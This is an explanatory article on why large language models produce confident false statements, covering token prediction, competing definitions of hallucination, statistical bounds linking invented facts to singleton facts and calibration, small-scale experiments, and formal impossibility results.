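# Whether fluent language models must invent facts and behave unpredictably

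## How language models write, and what it means to say they invent

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating what is likely to come next, given the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. They write grammatical, fitting prose on almost any subject, but some of it is untrue. For example, a lawyer who asks for precedents may receive the names of cases that no court ever heard. A model may also give different answers to the same question. Some researchers hold that any system that writes this freely must behave this way, while others hold that the behaviour results from how developers train and test the models and can be corrected. They disagree partly because they use the same words for different things.

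### One token at a time

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example of the unfinished text "The dog barks at the". From this text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. "Postman" might get 0.3, "cat" 0.2, and "therefore" almost nothing (the figures are illustrative). A selection step then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it selects a special token that marks the end of the answer.

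The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each w is a token and the bar means "given what came before".

The model does not look up facts at any point in this loop. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a very high probability because "The capital of France is Paris" is far more common in the training text than "The capital of France is Berlin". For the birthday of a little-known person, the model may spread its probability thinly over many dates, and the selection step will still pick one of them. To the reader, that date looks as certain as "Paris". "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, so the model writes it only if those tokens are probable enough to be selected.

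Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that invention comes from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever order it produces words in. They reject the loop itself as the cause, pointing out that a human speaker also produces one word at a time.

### Where the probabilities come from

In pretraining, the first stage, developers have the model predict each next token in a huge body of text, and adjust its internal numbers slightly each time to make the token that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, stresses that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language.

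Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives. If given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write four more questions, since lists of questions are also common in books and on websites.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, or on rewards from an automatic check. The model can learn to follow instructions and to output "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that reducing false statements is often one of the aims.

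### The scripted chatbot

Older customer-service chatbots matched each customer's message to a prewritten reply. A bank's staff, for example, would write one paragraph on lost cards and another on opening hours. Such a program cannot invent a refund policy, because it can only display sentences that someone at the bank approved, but it fails when a customer asks about something outside the script. A GPT-style model will answer almost anything, but its answers come with no guarantees.

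This contrast leads people to suspect a trade-off. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the field by Alansari and Luqman (2025), says that fluency "often comes at the cost of" false or fabricated information. It also notes that models fabricate less often when they only choose among predefined options, such as labelling a review positive or negative, than when they write open-ended text.

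The suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the two systems differ in more than one way. Fluency is the ability to produce grammatical, coherent and fitting text on almost any subject. Every sentence in the bank's script is grammatical, but the script lacks breadth, which is how much of the range of valid text a system can produce. A person also checked every sentence in the script before any customer saw it. The comparison therefore does not show whether the free writing or the missing check makes the difference.

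The scripted program does do well on two other properties, controllability and predictability. Controllability is how reliably developers and users can make output meet a stated requirement, including that it be true. Predictability is how well one can tell in advance what a system will output, including whether it will give the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question.

### What counts as a hallucination

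A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This definition excludes gibberish, a short story the user asked for, and a guess the model labels as a guess.

The word "hallucination" used to have a narrower meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. In work on chatbots, it now mostly refers to false statements about the world. The paper illustrates the resulting confusion with a model that is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher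 might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

Calling a statement false therefore requires saying what it is checked against. Some errors contradict the prompt. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, and the model's summary says the company exceeded them. Other errors contradict facts about the world, as when a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. Researchers often call the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic, though they draw the line in different places.

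*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures extrinsic errors against the model's training data, not the world. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers 2021, the year of the Tokyo games. The answer is false but agrees with the training text, so *HalluLens* does not count it as an extrinsic error. It does count a confident description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. Engineers have good reason to separate these errors, because newer documents would fix the first, while the second calls for abstention, or declining to answer. In both cases the user gets a false statement presented as fact, which the broad definition counts as a hallucination.

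Definitions of hallucination often omit the condition that the model presents the statement as fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. Some published hallucination figures may therefore include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty.

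Confabulation is a narrower term, for when a model lacks a fact and gives an arbitrary answer instead, often a different one each time. The term comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them.

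Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean an error that survives every rewording of the question and every setting of the selection step. They call an error that some rewording or setting corrects a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib answer would be a semantic illusion by their definition, since some of the draws were right. Outside discussions of their paper, confabulation means the arbitrary kind of error.

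### The dispute over the word

Many writers object to "hallucination" because the word describes human perception, and a language model perceives nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the alternatives. Several authors prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false memories that some patients produce without meaning to deceive. In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, which developers designed to be convincing, so a false sentence is not a malfunction.

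Fisher accepts part of this, arguing that models can bullshit but need not if they have suitable guardrails. The evidence is an anecdote. In October 2023, ChatGPT answered a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond with a detailed, invented story. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Fisher suspects that the system had begun checking its output, but leaves the cause open. Since models vary their answers anyway, two conversations are not enough to tell whether the system had changed or the answer differed by chance.

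In a 2025 reply, reported in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan point out that "bullshit" is as anthropomorphic as the words it would replace, and they find the other two metaphors more apt. Farquhar and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term because they think its wide use reflects an important phenomenon. Choosing among these names does not settle whether the phenomenon is avoidable. Fisher's disagreement with Hicks, Humphries and Slater comes closest, because it is about whether all language models are indifferent to truth or only some designs are.

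### False, varying and disobedient output

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The model gave false answers, gave a different one each time, and did not follow the instruction. Each of these problems can occur without the others.

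A model that has picked up a mistake from its training text can repeat it every time, in exactly the form the user wanted. Alansari and Luqman give "Jeddah" as an example of a wrong answer to a question about the capital of Saudi Arabia, which is Riyadh. A model that always answered "Jeddah" would be wrong but completely predictable. A model can also vary its wording without saying anything false. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which all mean the same thing. And a model asked for a one-sentence summary may return the same full paragraph on every attempt, with every statement in it accurate.

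A remedy for one of these faults may have no effect on another. If the selection step always took the most probable token, the birthday answers would largely stop varying, but the model could well give the same wrong date each time.

### Counting on ten questions

Suppose two models each get ten factual questions. Model A gets five right and three wrong, and abstains on the other two by outputting "I don't know". Model B gets eight right and two wrong. The error rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions, and OpenAI calls this the "rate of hallucination". *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, defines the hallucination rate differently, as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including partial answers and abstentions. One of the rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the total before dividing.

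| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 80% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 20% |
| Abstention rate | "I don't know" ÷ all questions | 20% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate as in *AA-Omniscience* | wrong ÷ all not answered correctly | 60% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate as in *KGHaluBench* | wrong ÷ all except abstentions | 37.5% | 20% |

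Model B gives fewer false answers than Model A but has a higher hallucination rate as *AA-Omniscience* defines it. Both figures are correct because the error rate measures how often a model answers falsely across all questions, while the hallucination rate measures how often it does so when it does not give the right answer. A headline that hallucination fell by half therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions the rate covers.

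### Three claims

The claim that every fluent system must hallucinate covers all possible systems, so testing cannot establish it. A mathematical proof could establish the claim if the proof's assumptions held for real systems, and a single counterexample would refute it. Kalai and colleagues mention two systems that never err, one that always outputs "I don't know" and one that copies passages from an error-free body of text. Neither is fluent in the required sense, so neither refutes the claim. A counterexample would have to write on almost any subject and abstain only where it lacked the fact. OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This argument indicates how a counterexample could work but does not yet provide one.

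The trade-off claim is that reducing hallucination makes a model less fluent, broad or useful. This is a matter of degree, and the best evidence comes from measuring the same model before and after a change. The claim would gain support if every method that lowered the error rate also lost correct answers or narrowed what the model could write. A method with no such loss would count against it. Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence and can be hard to interpret. In one that OpenAI published, the newer model had an error rate of 26%, compared with 75% for the older one, and almost the same accuracy, but it gave no answer to 52% of the questions. Most of those abstentions replaced errors, and whether they made the model less useful depends on what the user would have done with a wrong answer.

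The default claim is that training on text produces hallucination unless developers take further steps to prevent it. This can be true even if hallucination is avoidable, since post-training or a search engine might undo what pretraining does, so a well-behaved assistant isn't evidence against the claim. Testing it requires finding out whether base models invent facts, whether they do so even when their training text is free of errors, and whether anyone can predict how often. A base model that covered obscure facts without inventing any, and without outside help, would refute the claim.

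## Why learning to predict text produces invented facts

The main argument for the default claim is statistical, and it starts from the difference between predicting text and stating facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this difference with a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. The sentence is a good prediction of what people write, since many posts look like it, and a phone keyboard should offer "sandwich" after "tuna". But it is almost certainly false if a model produces it from scratch, because the lunches people could have eaten vastly outnumber the ones they did eat. A model that produces posts about lunch in the same proportions as people do will therefore describe many lunches that never happened.

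Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary because nobody could work them out from other facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follow from a rule that a model can learn. The argument covers only arbitrary facts, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic ones wrong. They also assume that the training text contains no errors. This makes the result stronger, since correcting errors in the data would not remove this cause of invented facts.

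*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, generalizes the argument to also cover questions and the answer "I don't know". A revised account with the same bounds, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

### From writing to recognising

The general argument compares writing a valid text with recognising one. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible texts a model might produce, leaving out gibberish, into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A true birthday and "I don't know" both belong in V, while a false birthday belongs in E. The recognition task, which they name Is-It-Valid, is to decide whether a given text belongs in V. Half of the test texts come from the same error-free source as the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from E.

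Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and to label it an error otherwise. (If a model produced nothing but errors, all equally often, each would have a probability of exactly 1/|E|.) The misclassification rate is the share of test texts that this rule labels wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any base model

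error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that falls in E. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually tiny, because there are far more wrong texts than right ones. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces texts whose probability is above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source of the training text.

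The proof treats the rule's two possible mistakes separately. The rule labels an error as valid only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the recognition test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The rule can also label a valid text as an error, if the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model places about as much of its output at or below this threshold as the source does. Valid texts can account for little of that output, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

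One person's birthday illustrates the formula. Suppose the training text doesn't mention the date, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound therefore requires an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

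Suppose the model always answers "I don't know" about this person. It makes no errors, but δ rises to 1 because the model puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs in the source. The bound then falls below zero, so it is consistent with any error rate. But a large δ does not make a model accurate. A model that always named the same wrong date would also have a δ of 1.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

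The bound therefore constrains base models only if they are calibrated. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. This is a modest requirement, because a forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every day would meet it without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one. Similarly, a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0.

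Pretraining pushes δ down through the quantity it minimises, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training source

p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to the text x. The loss is high when the model gives low probability to texts that occur. If the model produces the texts above the threshold less often than they occur, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and rescaling all the others to keep the total at 1, would lower the loss. If the model produces them too often, a multiplier slightly below 1 would lower it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss with respect to this multiplier, so δ must be close to 0 once training reaches a point where no small adjustment lowers the loss.

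This reasoning requires a model flexible enough to make the adjustment, as a large neural network should be. Researchers have also found related forms of calibration in pretrained models, including GPT-4 before its post-training.

The pretraining loss doesn't favour abstaining when the model lacks a fact. Pretraining pushes a model to output "I don't know" about as often as the writers of its training text did, and they mostly wrote about things they knew. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions would prevent most invented facts.

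### Facts that appear only once

How often a model must err on arbitrary facts depends on how many of them the training text left out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but statisticians can estimate their share from the text. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

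Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to facts. The singleton rate (called the "monofact" rate in their first paper) is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. It estimates how often further text from the same source would state a fact missing from the training text. In the theory, errors come from these missing facts, not from the facts that appeared once, which a model may well reproduce correctly.

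Kalai and colleagues work this out for a simplified world. Every question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and the training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". Whatever the training method, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm.

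Suppose 20% of the training examples about birthdays give a birthday that appears only once. With 364 wrong dates, the term 2/|E| subtracts 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million examples, the next term is 145.5/10,000, or about 1.5 points. If δ is 0, the floor is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. With one million examples, the same term is 117.9/1,000, or 11.8 points, and the floor drops to about 8%.

The floor is lower for a model trained on less text because the term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample, and small samples need a larger allowance. This does not mean that the model invents less. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method produces a calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, again with 99% probability. The table applies the floor and this ceiling to the birthday example.

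| Training examples about birthdays | Allowance for sample size | Floor on the error rate | Ceiling for the best calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none (the formula goes below zero) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With enough examples, the floor and the ceiling both come close to the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues therefore leave out the corrections when they summarise the result: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The 20% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement from real training text. The formula weights people by how often the text mentions them, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect more errors than it gives.

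### Which facts are at risk

The theory predicts different error rates for different kinds of fact. Most national capitals appear in many texts, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound predicts no errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. Dates of birth and death are riskier, because an obituary may be the only text that gives them. The minutes of a town meeting are full of details that appear in no other document. Collecting more text may not help much because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

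Invented books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and indexes and other papers repeat them, so few should be singletons. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The bound only sets a minimum, so these errors don't contradict it, but something else must cause them. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the cause is how neural networks store information, and note that a database of titles built from the same training text would be more reliable.

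In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat memorising facts as telling whether a claim is on a list, with too little memory to store the list exactly. They prove that, under their assumptions, the most efficient use of that memory gives high confidence to some claims that are not on the list, rather than abstaining or forgetting part of the list. This holds even with perfect data and optimal training, so repeating a fact in the training data does not guarantee that a model will get it right.

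### Causes other than missing facts

Anything that makes valid text hard to recognise also raises the bound, so Kalai and colleagues can apply it to errors unrelated to rare facts. One cause of such errors is a model that cannot represent the pattern it needs. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It cannot match "her mind" to the first and "his mind" to the second, so if both sentences are equally common it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

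Letter counting is a modern example. DEEPSEEK contains one D, but when asked to count the Ds, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. These models process the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right, so a better model was enough to fix this error.

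Unfamiliar prompts can also cause errors. For example, a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in the training text, where the riddle usually has a different answer or wording. Some answers are too hard to compute, such as the contents of an encrypted message. Training text also contains mistakes and conspiracy theories, which base models can repeat. Because the proofs assume error-free text, Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their lower bound.

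Models also make mistakes about facts they have learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description that fitted both except for one decisive detail. In their example, a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The model may still pick Einstein because texts so often mention him together with relativity.

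Hu and colleagues asked GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models 2,925 such questions in eight configurations, without web search. When the prompt gave only the candidates' names, the models chose the wrong one on 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. The singleton bound does not cover such errors, because the model could recall the fact but followed a more common association instead. Since the models had already been trained as assistants, the result does not show how much of the problem began in pretraining.

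### Testing the theory

Testing the bound on a commercial model would require counting the facts in its training text, which companies rarely release. Researchers have instead built small training sets in which they control how often each fact appears.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new records. Miao and Kearns varied how often the training records repeated, which changed the singleton rate. As that rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it.

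They then took small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families and trained them further on 10,000 made-up biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The training sets had singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on sets with fewer singletons learned faster and invented less.

The theory also implies that a less calibrated model can invent less, and Miao and Kearns tested this by deliberately damaging calibration. With the singleton rate fixed at about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucination in the smallest T5 model fell by roughly 40%. They attribute the drop to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated biographies and so drawing less often on its uncertain guesses. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while a model trained without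 the repetition kept slowly improving. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

The 40% figure may not carry over to current assistants. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to those assistants, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not check the inequality strictly, because the strength of the relationship varied between models and data sets. Kalai and colleagues describe the results as largely supporting their theory. The published version lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match Kalai's and Vempala's, so the study was less independent of the theory than an outside check would be.

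A more recent test with larger models found that raising the same statistic also had a benefit. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained two openly available models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of singletons, training examples whose combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, appeared only once. They also tested one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, on materials held back from the same database. As the share of singletons rose, this model produced more hallucinated formulas but also found more real materials that were missing from its training examples. The test counted only exact matches with the recorded material, so it may have missed other valid answers.

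Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that both increases occur because the model gives more probability to things it has not seen, and so produces more new truths and more new falsehoods. If half of the promising unseen candidates are real, the model should make about one discovery for each hallucination among them. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration got worse as the singleton rate rose, and extra singletons no longer brought extra discoveries. This fits calibration's role in the theory, although the experiment concerned discoveries, not the rate of false statements.

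### The database and the calculator

Despite the title of their 2023 paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala wrote in it that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues later argued that it is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a question-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. The program never hallucinates if the database entries are correct.

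The bound allows for this because it applies in full only to calibrated models. A language model that makes no errors must have a large δ, and the *Nature* version states that properly aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Post-training can move a model away from the proportions of its training text, although tests that reward guessing work against this.

Even for base models, "inevitable" is slightly too strong. The proof assumes that the training text leaves out some arbitrary facts and that the model stays calibrated. A model that perfectly copied the training source would not err, but Kalai and colleagues note that it would need a prohibitive amount of text. A model can also lose calibration by seeing the same text many times, as in the materials experiment. The default claim requires only the weaker conclusion that ordinary pretraining produces invented facts unless something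 further happens.

The database program refutes the claim that any system that answers questions must hallucinate. But it is not fluent. Like the bank's scripted chatbot, it cannot write a letter, summarise a report or explain why gold does not rust, unless someone has stored that exact question. It is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that fluent models must hallucinate, which concerns systems that write on almost any subject.

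A result from Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, appears to make the problem worse for fluent systems. They ask whether a model could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements absent from the training data. They prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate. Only a model that never goes beyond its training data avoids hallucination entirely. The database part of the program avoids it because it only repeats stored answers.

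The calculator does innovate, since it can correctly add two numbers that no text has put together. The proof does not apply to it because Das and Srivastava, following Kalai and Vempala, assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. It is also wrong for much of what a fluent writer produces, because many new sentences restate a fact in other words or follow from facts already given. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

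They also had simple models generate customer reviews, and hallucination correlated closely with innovation. But the judges only decided whether each text could be a review, so the experiment measured nonsense more than false facts.

The birthday example shows how far a fluent model would have to depart from calibration to avoid errors. Suppose that 20% of questions concern birthdays missing from the training text, and that the text never abstains. A model that gave every birthday it had learned and answered "I don't know" to the rest would make no errors. Its δ would be 0.2, the same as the share of missing birthdays. Compared with a calibrated model, it would lose only the answers guessed correctly by luck, about one in 365 of the questions on which it abstained, and it could write as freely as before about everything else. The bound allows such a model, but whether anyone can build one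 depends on whether a model has some usable signal of which facts it has learned.

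## What the impossibility proofs show about broad generators

The program with a database and a calculator never errs, but it cannot write freely. This leaves open whether a system that writes on almost any subject could also avoid inventing facts. Several computer scientists have tried to answer this with proofs, and some conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their results depend heavily on how they define hallucination and how much valid text they require a generator to be able to produce.

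### A wrong answer for every program

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that takes in text and returns text. They assume a "ground truth" that gives exactly one correct answer to every input. The model trains on examples of these correct answers, and they define it as hallucinating if it still gets at least one input wrong no matter how many examples it has seen.

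Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They make one numbered list of all the models, with a separate entry for each stage of a model's training, and another of all the possible questions. They then choose the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. The table shows this for three models and three questions with numerical answers, where each correct answer is the answer in bold plus 1.

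| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **7** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 1 | **2** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Model 2 gets question 1 right, but no model on the list can answer every question correctly. To make every model err infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to each question n that differs from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and every later question.

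The method works for any list of models that a program can generate, including a list of one. Every computable model therefore fails to learn some computable truth, whatever the model's size, training data or prompt.

But the proof fixes the models first, then defines the correct answers to differ from theirs. Real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what any model outputs. The correct answers in the proof are also computable, so some other program gets them all right. Xu and colleagues also name more natural tasks that models must fail. One is listing every string of a given length made from two letters, which takes exponentially long. Another is deciding whether one statement in first-order logic follows from another, which no program can always do. A model can decline such tasks without stating anything false.

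The proof does not show how often a model errs either. A model that is wrong on infinitely many questions could be right on every question that anyone ever asks. The proof also does not rule out abstention. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions. They argue that any answer it does give to a question outside its training data would be wrong under some possible truth, which means only that the answer could have been wrong. They add that the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from elsewhere, such as a database.

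The argument also applies to the bank's scripted chatbot, which would fail on some computable questions too. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that fluency causes these failures.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suppose users ask the first question on the list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from the twenty-first onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users meet one only about once in a million questions.

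In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) base their reply to Xu and colleagues on this point. They accept the impossibility result and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They then prove that a certain training method can push the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level. This holds whatever the truth is and whatever people tend to ask, as long as the training data is large enough and contains only acceptable answers.

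Their proof uses rote memorisation. The program stores the answers it has seen to questions up to a certain length, and returns an empty text for everything else. With enough data, it will have stored answers to nearly every question people are likely to ask. The data needed can be enormous, since letters and spaces form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. They do not propose the memoriser as a design. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limits of computation that Xu and colleagues identified.

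The memoriser also shows how far these definitions are from the usual one. Suzuki and colleagues count an empty reply as a hallucination whenever the truth requires a real answer, but in the ordinary sense an empty reply is an abstention. The memoriser never states anything false, though like the database program it is not fluent.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the obstacle inside the model, treating its components as bidders with partial knowledge that compete to shape the answer. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, no way of combining the components can meet four demands at once: report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supply, keep every relevant component contributing, and give the best answer their knowledge supports. The auction version of the theorem requires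 all the components to share some relevant fact and compete to assert it. A version in which they output probabilities requires them to disagree about the token that actually occurs. A version for the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, requires no disagreement but depends on a particular way of dividing the output among the components. Karpowicz stresses that the theorem concerns excess confidence and that the output need not be false. Some truthful replies also fall short of the demands. For example, a model asked about the outcome of trade talks might reply that two countries were negotiating but that it does not know the result. Karpowicz treats this as a sacrifice because users may find it unsatisfying, but it is not a hallucination in the usual sense.

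### Generating from an unknown language

Another line of work directly addresses how much valid text a generator can produce if it must stop producing invalid text. It began with *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which studies a game between a generator and an imaginary opponent, the adversary.

In this game, a language is any infinite set of strings. Both players have a numbered list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must output a string that belongs to the secret language and that the adversary has not yet revealed. The generator gets no feedback and no examples of invalid strings. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, everything it outputs is valid. The secret language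 stands for valid or true text, and strings outside it stand for hallucinations.

Suppose the strings are positive whole numbers. The candidate languages include the set of all these numbers and every set formed by combining a finite set of them with all the powers of ten (1, 10, 100 and so on). The adversary reveals 3, 100, 7 and 2. The secret language could be all the positive whole numbers or just 2, 3, 7 and the powers of ten. A generator that always outputs an unrevealed power of ten is right in both cases, without having to find out which language the adversary chose.

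Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some generator succeeds for every countable list, meaning every list whose members you can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because of older results on a harder task, naming the secret language. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that this task is impossible even for some simple lists, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists allow it.

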